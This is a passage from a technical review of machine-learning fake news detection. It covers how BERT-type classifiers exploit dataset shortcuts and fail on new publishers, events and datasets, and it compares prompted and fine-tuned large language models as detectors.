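The ideal test of pre-training would compare BERT with an identical transformer that starts from random values, but none of these studies does this. The closest substitute is Khan and colleagues' comparison of ELMo with a BiLSTM. Both are recurrent networks that read in both directions, but ELMo learned to predict words in a large collection of text before fine-tuning, while the BiLSTM started with only GloVe vectors.

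On Fake or Real News, the BiLSTM was 85% accurate, with about 190 errors, and ELMo was 93% accurate, with 89. BERT reached 96%. By this rough measure, pre-training a recurrent network gained eight points, and replacing it with a pre-trained transformer gained another three. ELMo is also much larger than the BiLSTM, with 93.6 million parameters, so some of the eight points may come from its size.

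The order reversed on the Combined Corpus, where ELMo was 91% accurate and the BiLSTM was 95% accurate, the same as BERT. The training set had about 64,000 articles instead of 5,000, which seems to have been enough for the BiLSTM to learn from labelled data most of what pre-training would have provided.

Khan and colleagues suggest that the transformers' accuracy is proportional to their number of parameters, but their comparison can't establish that size is the reason because the four models differ in several ways. RoBERTa did score higher than DistilBERT, which is about half its size. However, BERT and ELECTRA are almost as large as RoBERTa, and RoBERTa was also pre-trained on more text with larger batches.

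The extra accuracy also required more computation. On the Combined Corpus, one pass over the training data took 36 minutes for DistilBERT, 52 for BERT and 67 for RoBERTa on the same type of GPU. Khan and colleagues say DistilBERT took almost half as long as the other two, which is roughly right for RoBERTa but not for BERT. DistilBERT scored 93%, no better than Naive Bayes, which doesn't need a GPU.

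### How many labelled articles does each model need?

Khan and colleagues trained Naive Bayes, a BiLSTM and RoBERTa on smaller samples of Fake or Real News. With 500 labelled articles, RoBERTa was more than 90% accurate, the BiLSTM was below 80% and Naive Bayes reached 65%. With 5,000, RoBERTa reached 98%, while the other two were still below 90%, less than RoBERTa achieved with 500.

RoBERTa was 84% accurate when fine-tuned on 300 articles, but its accuracy fell quickly with fewer. Fine-tuning has to teach the model which differences between texts matter for the task, and in a very small sample too many of the differences are due to chance.

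The curve probably exaggerates how badly simple models do on small samples. Khan and colleagues chose the version of Naive Bayes that did best on the full data, which used bigrams. In a sample of 500 articles, most bigrams occur only once or twice, and many bigrams in a new article won't appear in the sample at all. A model that used single words would have had fewer unseen terms. Ahmed's 92% with 2,000 election articles suggests that logistic regression or an SVM on TF-IDF would also have done better.

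Naive Bayes improved slowly beyond 2,500 articles, while the BiLSTM kept gaining. This fits the results on the Combined Corpus, where the BiLSTM was two points ahead. Reusens and colleagues found a similar trend across their five tasks. The BiLSTM's average rank improved from 4.19 on datasets with fewer than 10,000 texts to 2.79 on those with at least 50,000. On the small datasets, RoBERTa had the best average rank, 4.03, but logistic regression with TF-IDF was close behind at 4.34. That difference is far too small to be significant, and only two of the eight small datasets are about fake news.

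On this evidence, a pre-trained model is still the better choice for a language or subject with only a few hundred labelled articles. Khan and colleagues make this point about languages such as Bangla and Italian, which already have pre-trained models. But they tested only English, and a model pre-trained on less text may not learn as efficiently from small samples.

### Text length and subject

Longer texts seem easier to classify. Khan and colleagues trained Naive Bayes on the same number of texts (5,000) from each of their datasets and found that accuracy increased with average text length. LIAR's statements average 18 words, while the articles in the Combined Corpus average 644 and those in Fake or Real News 765.

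The three datasets differ in more than text length, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. LIAR's labels come from fact-checkers, while the other two datasets are labeled mainly by publisher. A longer article would be easier to classify because it contains more clues to its publisher, but LIAR's short statements lack both the length and the publisher labels. Cutting the same articles to different lengths would test the effect of length more directly. The LightGBM study came close to this on ISOT, where a linear SVM made far fewer errors on full texts than on titles alone.

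Text beyond the first few hundred words seems to add less. RoBERTa reached 98% on Fake or Real News with its input limited to 300 tokens, well short of a typical article. Naive Bayes, which has no such limit, made about seven times as many errors.

Khan and colleagues also examined which fake articles in the Combined Corpus their model misclassified as real. About half of these (49.6%) were about health and research, and 27.6% were about politics. They infer that fake health news is more convincing, but these percentages are shares of the mistakes and don't show how often the model misclassified fake articles on each topic. If half of the fake articles in the test set were about health, we would expect about half of the mistakes to be about health too. The words "said", "study" and "research", which were frequent in the misclassified articles, are a better clue to why the model erred, since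 it may have associated such words with real reporting.

### Preprocessing and extra features

Removing stop words made little difference in the most direct test. When Lee kept them in the TF-IDF vocabulary, accuracy on ISOT rose from 89.2% to 90.1% with single words (about 80 articles) but fell from 89.1% to 88.7% with bigrams (about 36 articles). The vocabulary was limited to 300 features, so keeping words like "the" and "of" pushed other words out. The effect could be different in a model with thousands of features.

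Sentiment scores were no more useful. Adding them to the SVM's lexical features left accuracy unchanged on LIAR and the Combined Corpus, and lowered it by one point on Fake or Real News. Khan and colleagues explain that people can invent both positive and negative stories.

Differences in cleaning matter more when they affect only some models. Khan and colleagues removed stop words and stemmed the text for every model, including those that used GloVe and BERT. Stemming suits neither GloVe nor BERT, so this probably put the neural models at a disadvantage, though RoBERTa still reached 98%. Reusens and colleagues cleaned the text only for the traditional models, reasoning that neural networks can use raw text. This gave each model suitable input, but RoBERTa received punctuation and numbers that logistic regression did not. Running logistic regression on the raw text as well would show how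 much of RoBERTa's seven-point lead on McIntire depends on that extra input.

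## What the classifiers learn, and how they fail on new sources, topics and dates

BERT-type models classify 98% to 99% of articles correctly on several of the datasets described above, but they often score only 40% to 80% on publishers, events or datasets that were absent from training. Much of their accuracy must therefore come from shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in one dataset but have no bearing on whether a text is true. Examples include the name of a news agency, or of a celebrity who was in the news when the compilers collected their fake examples.

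### The marks of Reuters in ISOT

In ISOT, the most obvious shortcut is the word "Reuters", because all the real articles come from that news agency. One sample in *fake news dataset*, hosted on Hugging Face, opens with "WEST PALM BEACH, Fla (Reuters)". Searching for that word would be enough to classify such articles correctly, without machine learning.

ISOT is still easy to classify after the name "Reuters" is removed. In the student report *Detecting Fake News*, removing features linked to Reuters lowered accuracy but left it high. Lee's 96.9% with frozen BERT vectors also came from articles without the name. A classifier can learn other Reuters habits, such as giving the day of the week. The sample article from West Palm Beach reports what Donald Trump "said on Thursday", and Rashkin and colleagues had already found "on monday" among the strongest signs of trusted news in a different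 collection.

To measure how little text a classifier needs, Thibault and colleagues trained a random forest on only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset, excluding stop words. They flagged a dataset if the forest did much better than random guessing, because 40 common words shouldn't reveal whether a story is true. They then trained another forest on the publication date alone. ISOT failed both tests, so a classifier can use names and events in the news to help predict the label, as probably happened in Ahmed's first experiment.

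FA-KES, the collection of reports about the Syrian war, passed both tests, and LIAR passed the word test. Both are among the datasets on which text classifiers do worst. Of the two collections by Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, the celebrity stories failed the word test, while the crowdsourced excerpts, in which every real story has a fake version about the same subject, passed it.

Thibault and colleagues found that at least half of the short claims they sampled cannot be judged without a search, so a classifier given only the text of such claims may have only shortcuts to learn from. If one text-only model outscores another on these claims, it may simply be better at finding shortcuts.

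### New publishers

A random split puts documents from the same publishers in both the training and test sets. Przybyła (2020), in *Capturing the Style of Fake News*, measured how much this helps classifiers, using 103,219 documents from 223 sites. PolitiFact had listed 205 of the sites as fake news or impostor sites, and the other 18 were outlets that Americans trusted in a Pew Research Center survey. Each document had the same label as its site.

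Przybyła ran five-fold cross-validation in three ways. The first assigned documents to folds at random. The second sorted them into 100 automatically generated topics and kept each topic in a single fold, so that the test topics never appeared in the training data. The third kept each site in a single fold for the same reason. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Random split | New topics | New sites |
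|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words and short phrases | 99.1 | 98.9 | 70.8 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 99.8 | 99.7 | 79.6 |
| Style features | 92.7 | 91.7 | 81.0 |
| BiLSTM, averaged over sentences | 89.9 | 89.2 | 82.5 |

BERT made about 250 errors on the random split and about 21,000 when tested on articles from sites that were not in its training data. The two models that performed worst on the random split performed best on the new sites.

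Przybyła tested the classifiers on new topics, but only with documents from sites in the training data. A model that recognised the site didn't need to know anything about the topic, which may be why new topics seemed to cause almost no trouble. Separating the two effects would require a test on new topics from new sites.

Przybyła designed the last two models to avoid shortcuts. The style model uses parts of speech, capitalisation and broad word categories instead of the words themselves. The BiLSTM scores each sentence separately and averages the scores, so a single sentence that names the site can't determine the result. The evaluation used 103,219 documents, but each fold contained only three or four trusted outlets, which makes the two models' lead over BERT on new sites less certain. The BiLSTM's lead of 2.9 points amounts to about 3,000 documents, roughly half the 6,019 that came from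 the largest trusted outlet.

In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison and added a control. They used NELA, a large collection of articles whose labels come from Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of their sites, and compared a random split with five splits by site. For the control, they used the random split again but shuffled the labels among the sites, so that "reliable" and "unreliable" were arbitrary. A model can do well on the shuffled labels only by recognising which site an article came from.

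| Model and input | Random split | New sites | Random split, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, TF-IDF, title | 77.5 | 67.2 | 66.3 |
| RoBERTa, title | 85.2 | 70.4 | 74.4 |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.9 | 80.4 | 95.0 |

With whole articles, RoBERTa learned the meaningless labels almost as well as the real ones, so its 96.9% score on the random split is no evidence that it learned anything about reliability. Some of what it learned did carry over to new sites, where it was 80.4% accurate. Memorised sites are no help there, and guessing would score 50%. Zhou and colleagues therefore go a little too far in concluding that the models just memorise site identities.

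RoBERTa's accuracy on new sites depended heavily on which sites they were. It ranged from below 60% to above 90% across the five splits, so a researcher who tried only one split could have reported either a failure or a success. The average was 80.4%, with a standard deviation of 12 points and a standard error of about 5 points.

Zhou and colleagues found that the sites RoBERTa classified best were those most similar to training sites with the same label. This is plausible, but they measured similarity with RoBERTa's own article vectors. Training pushes together the vectors of articles that the model classifies as unreliable, so a correctly classified site will tend to be close to others with its label for that reason alone. A similarity measure that didn't come from the classifier would be more convincing.

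They also combined the predictions for all of a site's articles by majority vote. This classified 85% of new sites correctly, compared with 69% for always giving the more common label. Results were worse for sites with fewer than 100 articles, which is a problem for judging newly launched sites because they have few articles.

### New events and later dates

Rumour datasets have the same problem with events. Twitter15 and Twitter16 contain tweets labelled true, false, unverified or non-rumour. In *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*, Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany (2021) trained a random forest to predict these labels from only the first three digits of each tweet's ID, which depend on when the tweet was posted.

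On Twitter15, this forest had a macro F1 of 80.1%, compared with about 25% for guessing and 91.0% for the best published model. On Twitter16, it had no access to the words but nearly matched models that use the text of the tweets and the discussion around them. Pelrine and colleagues call the Twitter16 result state-of-the-art in their abstract, but in the body of the paper they write only that it approaches the best score of 92.4%.

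Text classifiers don't usually receive tweet numbers, but words can reveal the date too. In Twitter16, 63 tweets contain "Trump" and none is labeled "true". The word "Steve" is a strong sign of a false tweet because the dataset contains 12 exact copies and 5 near-copies of one false post about Steve Jobs. If a random split puts copies in both the training and test sets, the classifier is tested on a post it was trained on.

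*Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) traced the copies to how researchers had built the datasets. The researchers picked an event, searched Twitter for its keywords and gave every matching tweet the same label. Twitter15 has 80 tweets about the death of the actor Paul Walker, all marked true, and 78 of them contain his name. When Wu and Hooi kept each event entirely in training or entirely in testing, the best accuracy on Twitter16 fell from 90.2% to 44.3%. BERT scored 37.9%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four labels.

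Results were similar on PHEME, a collection of tweets about breaking news. Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to label rumours about its five largest events as true, false or unverified. Macro F1 was 81.2% with a random split, but 24.2% when they trained on four events and tested on the fifth, the Charlie Hebdo attack. BERT-Tiny, which has only 4 million parameters and had been among the worst of their language models on the random split, did best on the new event, at 36.5%. The ranking means little because it comes from one run on one event, but all nine language models did badly.

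For news articles, the effect of time alone is less clear. Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa on NELA articles from 2018 and tested it on each month of 2019. Accuracy didn't fall steadily as the gap grew, but they warned that a major event such as COVID-19 might change this. Kishi and colleagues later trained BERT on NELA's 2019 articles, and its macro F1 dropped from 0.787 on other 2019 articles to 0.613 on 2020 articles.

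The pandemic may have caused part of this drop, but the 2020 collection differs in other ways. It covers 519 publishers instead of 261, and unreliable articles make up 52% of the data Kishi and colleagues used, compared with 22% in 2019. A model trained mostly on reliable articles will tend to predict "reliable" too often when half the articles are unreliable. Testing on 2020 articles from the same publishers, in the same proportions, would give a better estimate of the effect of time.

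### From one dataset to another

Cross-dataset tests change the publishers, topics, dates and often the definition of "fake" all at once. They show how much a classifier's performance depends on its dataset, but not which of these differences matters most.

In *Fake News Detection and Behavioral Analysis*, Li, Kollapally and colleagues (2023) trained BERT separately on news headlines, full articles and the COVID-19 posts from the Constraint competition, then tested each model on all three. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the bottom row giving the accuracy of a program that always answers "real".

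| Trained on | Headlines | Articles | COVID-19 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 93.5 | 73.7 | 42.7 |
| Articles | 39.2 | 97.1 | 46.5 |
| COVID-19 posts | 48.3 | 38.7 | 95.6 |
| Always "real" | 55.0 | 64.0 | 52.3 |

Only one of the six transfers, from headlines to articles, did better than labeling every item "real". Those two datasets come partly from the same collections, so the model may have trained on the headlines of the articles it later classified.

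The scores of 39% are odd because a model that had learned nothing useful should score close to 50% on balanced data, and somewhat above or below that on these sets, depending on which label it preferred. The model trained on articles did worse on headlines than it would have by labelling them all fake or all real. Either the clues it relied on were associated with the opposite label in the new data, or the datasets that Li and colleagues merged didn't all use the same code for "fake".

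The second explanation is a real possibility in this field. In *Exploring the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models*, Hoy and Koulouri tested whether classifiers transfer between datasets of political news from about the same period, including ISOT and the Kaggle set. They report that accuracy fell by around 50%, a surprisingly large drop for such similar data. However, they describe the Kaggle labels as 0 for fake and 1 for true, while the earlier field list gives 1 for unreliable and 0 for reliable. If they used the labels in reverse, a model that transferred well to or from the Kaggle set would appear to fail completely.

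Kishi and colleagues trained BERT on four datasets. The table shows macro F1, with NELA's articles labelled by publisher.

| Trained on | Kaggle | FakeNewsNet | ISOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 0.631 | 0.437 | 0.816 |
| FakeNewsNet | 0.462 | 0.768 | 0.482 |
| ISOT | 0.354 | 0.224 | 0.999 |
| NELA, 2019 | 0.671 | 0.600 | 0.961 |

The model trained on ISOT was almost perfect on ISOT and the worst of the four everywhere else. It seems to have learned to recognise Reuters articles and treat nearly everything else as fake. About a quarter of the FakeNewsNet articles are fake, so calling every article fake would give a macro F1 of 0.198 there, close to the model's 0.224. On the Kaggle set, giving every article the same label would score about a third, close to the model's 0.354.

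The Kaggle row is also strange, because Kishi and colleagues got only 0.631 on the competition's official test set, while other researchers report 95% to 99% on random splits of the same dataset. Kishi and colleagues suggest that the official split leaks less information from training to testing. That wouldn't explain why the same model did much better on ISOT, which it had never been trained on, than on its own test set. Competition organisers normally keep test labels secret, so the labels that Kishi and colleagues obtained may contain errors. If they do, all the scores in the Kaggle column are too low.

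Blackledge and Atapour-Abarghouei hoped that transformers, with their varied pre-training, would transfer better than older models. They trained seven classifiers on ISOT and tested them on the Combined Corpus of Khan and colleagues, then did the reverse. The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the seven.

| Model | ISOT, same dataset | ISOT to Combined | Combined, same dataset | Combined to ISOT |
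|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 97.7 | 64.1 | 96.2 | 72.6 |
| LSTM | 96.9 | 63.2 | 94.2 | 68.1 |
| DistilBERT | 98.9 | 67.0 | 98.3 | 77.5 |
| BERT | 99.0 | 71.1 | 98.0 | 67.0 |
| DeBERTa | 99.7 | 69.7 | 98.8 | 73.0 |

(They also give 67.0% for BERT's transfer from ISOT, but its recall on each class implies 71.1%.)

As we would expect, BERT trained on ISOT found 90% of the fake articles in the Combined Corpus but accepted only 53% of the real ones. When trained on the Combined Corpus and tested on ISOT, it accepted 97% of the real articles but found only 31% of the fake ones. The Combined Corpus includes both Breitbart and Reuters among its real sources, so this model may have learned that heavily partisan articles can be real, and then accepted many of ISOT's fake political stories.

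### Do simple models lose more than BERT?

BERT usually stays ahead of word-count models on new data, but its lead varies widely. On Przybyła's new sites, the bag of words lost 28 points and BERT lost 20, so BERT's lead grew from less than one point to almost nine. With the titles that Zhou and colleagues used, RoBERTa lost 15 points and logistic regression lost 10, which cut RoBERTa's lead from eight points to three. In the test by Blackledge and Atapour-Abarghouei, BERT beat logistic regression by seven points in one direction and trailed it by almost six in the other.

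Pre-training therefore gives some protection, but much less than you would expect from the scores on random splits. A more powerful model is better at learning whatever separates the classes, including the publisher's identity. RoBERTa scored 95% on shuffled labels, compared with 66% for logistic regression on titles. Its longer input partly explains the gap, but even on titles alone RoBERTa learned the arbitrary labels better.

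The evidence on recurrent networks is contradictory. Przybyła's BiLSTM lost only seven points on new sites, while the LSTM in the table above lost 34 points in one direction and 26 in the other. The tests differ, since moving to a new dataset is a larger change than moving to new sites within one. Averaging over sentences may also have helped Przybyła's network more than its recurrent layers did. Fine-tuning BERT to score each sentence and averaging the scores in the same way would test this.

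None of these studies tested a CNN-LSTM on publishers absent from its training data. The closest evidence comes from the hybrid model by Nasir and colleagues, which transferred poorly from ISOT to another dataset. There is no sign that adding convolutions makes a recurrent network rely less on shortcuts.

### The worst case

*Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) creates shortcuts deliberately, whereas those in the tests so far were accidents of data collection. It uses a language model, Llama 3, to rewrite both fake and real texts from 16 datasets in particular styles while keeping the content. In one version, one label is paired with simple words and the other with complex words, and the test set then reverses the pairing.

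Suppose all the fake training texts use simple words and all the real ones use complex words, while the test texts reverse this pattern. A classifier that relied only on vocabulary would be right on every training text and wrong on every test text. One that ignored vocabulary would do about as well as it had on the original data.

BERT's average accuracy was 78.1% on the original data. It fell to 17.3% with general rewriting and to 7.0% with simple and complex words, so BERT relied almost entirely on the added style. Three methods designed to resist such biases also fell below 25%.

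This is a worst-case design, because fake news outside the experiment may change style but is unlikely to swap styles with real news suddenly. If style predicts the training labels at least as well as content does, nothing in the data favors relying on content. An accuracy far below 50% also depends on the reversal. If style had merely become uninformative at test time, a classifier that relied on it would have scored about 50%.

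The researchers also kept BERT frozen, and the style of a rewritten text is probably one of the easiest features to extract from its fixed output. Fine-tuned BERT might do better or worse, since it can learn new features of either kind. The 17.3% therefore shows how completely a trained detector can rely on a shortcut, but it is not a forecast of accuracy in use.

In one variant, Llama 3 wrote in the style of a young or an elderly person, and BERT's accuracy only fell to 73.4%. Expert annotators could hardly tell which age the text was meant to imitate, so there was little for BERT to learn.

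Wan and colleagues also tested naturally occurring shortcuts by selecting existing texts so that a property such as positive sentiment went with one label in training and the other in testing. On GossipCop, the accuracy of a frozen DeBERTa model fell from 79.1% to 25.6% when the property was how predictable the text was to a language model. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 43 items, but a drop of 23 correct answers is still too large to attribute to chance. On both Kaggle datasets they used, the same selection lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, perhaps because those datasets contain stronger clues that the selection did not remove.

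### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to split the data by publisher and date. This prevents researchers from reporting 97% for a model that would score 80% on a new site, though it doesn't improve the classifier. Zhou and colleagues recommend it for all future datasets. Their results show that one such split isn't enough, so researchers should average over several.

They also suggest training a simple bag-of-words model first. On r/Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts, logistic regression reached 86.9% and the published BERT models 86.4%. If a much more powerful model does no better, individual words are probably enough to predict the label. Pelrine and colleagues propose a quick equivalent check for dates, which is to train a random forest on the digits of the tweet's ID number.

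Masking removes suspicious words before training, and it often lowers accuracy on the original dataset only slightly. When Li and colleagues deleted hashtags and account names from the COVID-19 posts, BERT's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 94.8%. They attribute the small drop to how few posts contain either, but their counts are implausible. They report 6,764 hashtags in only 648 posts, or more than ten per post, so their program may have missed many hashtags. They also didn't test whether masking helped on other data, which is its purpose.

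Przybyła's style model gives a better idea of the benefit of masking, because it in effect masks every word, replacing it with its part of speech or a broad category. It scored 6 points lower than the bag of words on the random split but 10 points higher on new sites. In one article, "idiots" and "outrage" were among the words that contributed most to its verdict of low credibility, while the bag of words relied on "Barack Obama" and "Democrats". The style model still scored 12 points lower on new sites than on the random split, possibly because some web pages kept standard text, such as invitations to share an article, whose grammar differs from site to site.

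Adding training data from many publishers had the largest measured effect. When Kishi and colleagues added NELA's 2019 articles, labeled by publisher rating, to the training data, macro F1 rose by an average of 27 points on other datasets and fell by only 0.7 points on the original one. For example, the model trained on Kaggle improved from 0.437 to 0.572 on FakeNewsNet and from 0.816 to 0.927 on ISOT. A model trained on NELA alone scored even higher on both, so the improvement came from the NELA data rather than from combining datasets. Some of the gain could come from overlap if NELA and the test sets share publishers.

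NELA's crude publisher ratings were more useful here than no labels. Kishi and colleagues also tried using NELA's text without the ratings, by training BERT to give the same prediction when its input changed slightly. This raised scores on the original datasets by 0.7 points on average, but the score for transfer from Kaggle to ISOT fell from 0.816 to 0.616.

Blackledge and Atapour-Abarghouei tried removing opinion articles from the training data, reasoning that opinions can't be fact-checked. When they trained DeBERTa on the filtered Combined Corpus, its accuracy on ISOT rose from 73.0% to 80.8%. This is their headline result, but only three of the seven models improved. DistilBERT fell from 77.5% to 71.4%, and BERT hardly changed. When they trained on ISOT and tested on the Combined Corpus, DeBERTa lost two points with filtering. They trained the filter on only 50 articles and it was 78%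 accurate, so it must have removed plenty of ordinary news too. They ran each model only once, so DeBERTa's gain could easily be luck.

Wan and colleagues use a language model to paraphrase each training text, summarise its facts and make its tone neutral. The classifier then trains on several versions with the same label but different styles, so style no longer predicts the label. They report that this consistently made trained detectors more robust to the styles they had injected. However, the remedy closely resembles the attack, since both use a language model to change the wording. It may help less against the publisher and event shortcuts in ordinary datasets, because a neutral summary can still include names that predict the label, such as Paul Walker.

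It would be better to avoid the shortcuts when building the dataset. Pelrine and colleagues suggest, but did not try, keeping the fake tweets, which are hard to find, and replacing the real ones with others from the same dates as the fakes. The paired excerpts of Pérez-Rosas and colleagues apply the same principle to topics, but someone had to write each fake by hand.

### When publisher style is a fair clue

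Some of this is arguably not a failure, because a classifier that recognises publishers' style is using real evidence if the publishers stay the same. A site that has invented many stories will probably invent more, and people also judge a story by where it comes from.

Wu and Hooi's results seem to support this. They added a summary of each account's other posts to a simple classifier and tested it on new events. Accuracy on Twitter16 rose to 64.9%, 20.6 points above the best existing model. The gain was 19.0 points on Twitter15 but only 2.9 on PHEME.

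The difference between the datasets suggests another explanation. Twitter15 and Twitter16 combine tweets from several older collections, some of which supplied only one label. An account's style may therefore reveal which collection a tweet came from, and sometimes its label. Wu and Hooi gave a random forest only the number of reactions to a tweet and the time they spanned. It scored 55.6% on new events in Twitter16, better than any of the existing models, but only 26.9% on PHEME, which has a single source. Splitting the data by account as well as by event would show how much of the gain is real.

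Even where publisher style is good evidence, a classifier may not be the best way to use it. If we know that an article comes from a listed site, looking up the site takes less work and leads to fewer mistakes. A text classifier is more useful when the source is missing, for example when someone has pasted the article into a post, or when the same people open a new site and keep the same writing style.

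The set of unreliable publishers also changes quickly. PolitiFact compiled its list in 2017, and by 2019 fewer than a quarter of the sites that Przybyła took from it were still active. Trusted outlets last much longer, so a classifier that has mostly learned to recognise them will look stable. But it risks rejecting honest new outlets, much as the model trained on ISOT seems to have rejected nearly everything that wasn't from Reuters.

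Przybyła presents the style-based model's 81% on new sites as an answer to Potthast and colleagues, who had concluded that style-based fake news detection doesn't work. The two results are compatible, because Przybyła's model separated two kinds of publisher, which Potthast and colleagues could also do fairly well. They failed to find the false articles within the hyperpartisan group, and Przybyła couldn't test that with labels for whole sites.

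## Large language models as detectors and as writers of fake news, 2023 to 2026

Large language models (LLMs) can classify an article without any labelled examples, which makes them an alternative to BERT for detection. They can also write and reword articles, which changes the clues that detectors rely on. LLMs used with prompting alone have usually done worse than small fine-tuned models on the field's standard datasets. A fine-tuned LLM does better than BERT, but it needs the same labelled examples and far more computing power.

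### Prompting and fine-tuning an LLM

LLMs such as GPT-3.5 are transformers, like BERT, but they are much larger and learn by predicting the next token from the ones before it. To classify an article, researchers include it in a prompt, ask whether it is fake or real, and take the model's next word as the prediction. This is called zero-shot prompting because the prompt contains no labelled examples. Few-shot prompting adds a few labelled articles to the prompt. Neither method changes the model's parameters.

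The model gives every possible next word a score, so researchers can compare the scores for "real" and "fake". If they are 2.0 and 1.2, a softmax over the two gives a 69% probability of "real". Zero-shot prompting doesn't adjust the threshold to the dataset, so an LLM that is biased towards "real" will label most fake articles as real, even if it consistently gives them a lower probability of "real" than it gives real articles. Without examples, the LLM also can't learn what the dataset counts as fake, such as whether satire is included. A few examples in the prompt can help with both problems.

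Fine-tuning works as it does for BERT, but adjusting billions of parameters takes a lot of memory. Researchers therefore often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix W fixed and learns a small addition to it:

W′ = W + (α / r) BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, and α sets the size of the change. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With r = 32, A and B together contain 262,144, or 1.6% as many.

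### GPT-3.5 did worse than BERT

Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Bad Actor, Good Advisor* that GPT-3.5 could often expose fake news and give sensible reasons, but was less accurate than a fine-tuned BERT. They attribute the lower accuracy to how GPT-3.5 combined its reasons. It could comment on an article's style or its conflict with common sense, but was bad at judging which points should determine the verdict.

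They therefore gave the written reasons to a small BERT-based model, which learned from labelled articles when to rely on them. This improved the small model. They also trained a version that imitates the combined system without needing an LLM for each new article, which makes it much cheaper to use.

Buchholz (2023), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of GPT-3 in Detecting False Political Statements*, got a similar result on LIAR's six grades. Fine-tuned GPT-3 was 29.5% accurate and GPT-3.5 with zero-shot prompting was 26.6% accurate, compared with 27.0% for Wang's CNN from 2017. The fine-tuned model classified about 32 more statements correctly than the CNN, on a test set of nearly 1,300. Fine-tuning cost $111, while prompting GPT-3.5 for the whole test set cost $2.

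Buchholz also asked GPT-3.5 for evidence, and one answer shows why readers should check an LLM's reasons. The claim, which PolitiFact had rated mostly true, was that Bernie Sanders voted against the Brady Bill, a gun control law. GPT-3.5 labeled the claim false, wrote that Sanders had voted for the bill, and cited a PolitiFact article.

In *FakeGPT*, Huang, Shu and colleagues (2023) were more positive about ChatGPT as a detector, though they also saw room for improvement. They tested how consistent ChatGPT was and improved its answers with a prompt that directed it to typical features of fake news.

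### Newer LLMs on the old datasets

The most direct recent comparison comes from *MANTIS* (October 2026), which is mainly about making detectors robust to rewriting. *MANTIS* uses balanced samples of both parts of FakeNewsNet and tests on the most recent 20% of the articles in each class, which gives 90 test articles from PolitiFact and 1,584 from GossipCop. The table shows macro F1 in per cent on the original articles.

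| Model | Method | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Fine-tuned | 86.6 | 74.8 |
| RoBERTa | Fine-tuned | 89.8 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Zero-shot | 70.9 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | Zero-shot | 72.7 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | Zero-shot | 79.5 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Zero-shot | 80.4 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Fine-tuned | 93.0 | 77.7 |

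Fine-tuning raised the smaller Llama model's score by 22 points on PolitiFact and 25 on GossipCop. The fine-tuned model beat BERT by six points on PolitiFact, a difference of only about six articles, and by three points on GossipCop, a difference of about 46. The GossipCop result is good evidence that an LLM can learn the task better than BERT. But fine-tuning mattered much more than size, since the prompted Llama with 70 billion parameters scored far below BERT, which has 110 million.

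Some of the fine-tuned models' lead probably comes from learning how the datasets were put together. A fine-tuned model can learn the style of E! Online, for example, which is the source of GossipCop's real stories, but a prompted LLM has no basis for treating that style as a sign of truth. Qwen2.5's 60.6% accuracy and its macro F1 on GossipCop together imply that it gave about 85% of the articles the same label. Choosing a better threshold on a few hundred labelled articles might have raised its accuracy without fine-tuning.

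None of these prompted models was among the strongest commercial LLMs of late 2026, so the table doesn't show how those would do on the same articles.

Another October 2026 paper, Arif, Fodeh-Jarad and colleagues' *A Large Language Model (LLM) Approach to COVID-19 Fake News Detection*, reports that GPT-2, fine-tuned rather than prompted, beat BERT by 96.3% to 95.3%. GPT-2 is an LLM from 2019, and its smallest version is about the size of BERT-base. The researchers used 6,420 posts, apparently the training part of the Constraint competition data, and tested on about 20% of them, so the lead is about 13 posts.

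Their results also contain a likely error. BERT, ALBERT, XLNet and XLM-RoBERTa (a multilingual version of RoBERTa) have identical accuracy, precision, recall and F1 to four decimal places. Arif and colleagues suggest that the models converged because the dataset was small and the settings were similar. That could explain similar scores, but four models with different pre-training are very unlikely to match on all four measures.

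### Replies to misinformation on Reddit

In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared small fine-tuned models with commercial LLMs on a related task, classifying Reddit comments by how they respond to misinformation. The labels therefore don't show whether the comments themselves are true. The 900 comments are about three claims that PolitiFact had rated false or mostly false, including one that a billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California. Each comment is labelled as believing the claim, correcting it or doing neither, and the three classes are equally common.

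Fine-tuned RoBERTa had a macro F1 of 0.62 and DistilBERT had 0.59. The researchers queried the LLMs in April 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.50, Gemini Flash Lite 2.5 0.48 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.42. Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

These scores come from generic labels, such as "spreads misinformation", that fit the data poorly. Comments about the water claim count as belief if they express outrage or anger at billionaires, which most people wouldn't call spreading misinformation. The prompt also gave the LLMs the comment and the labels but not the claim. RoBERTa could learn both the claims and the labelling rules from a few hundred examples per topic.

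The gap shrank when Lee and colleagues used labels written for each topic, such as "outrage" and "fact-check". Sonnet's average over the three topics rose to 0.57, five points below RoBERTa. Its average F1 for belief was 0.55, slightly higher than RoBERTa's 0.52, although the researchers emphasise belief as the class that fine-tuning helps most. They had chosen the labels after studying the annotated comments, so the LLMs benefited somewhat from the labelled data. The results still suggest that the LLMs had struggled mainly because of how the task was described.

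### When the model already knows the answer

An LLM's training data may include reports on whether an old news story was true. In 2016, a hoax claimed that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump. A model trained years later on web pages may have processed many articles debunking the hoax, so it can give the right answer without examining the text. This is useful for recognising old hoaxes that people share again, but it is little evidence of how well the model would classify a new story.

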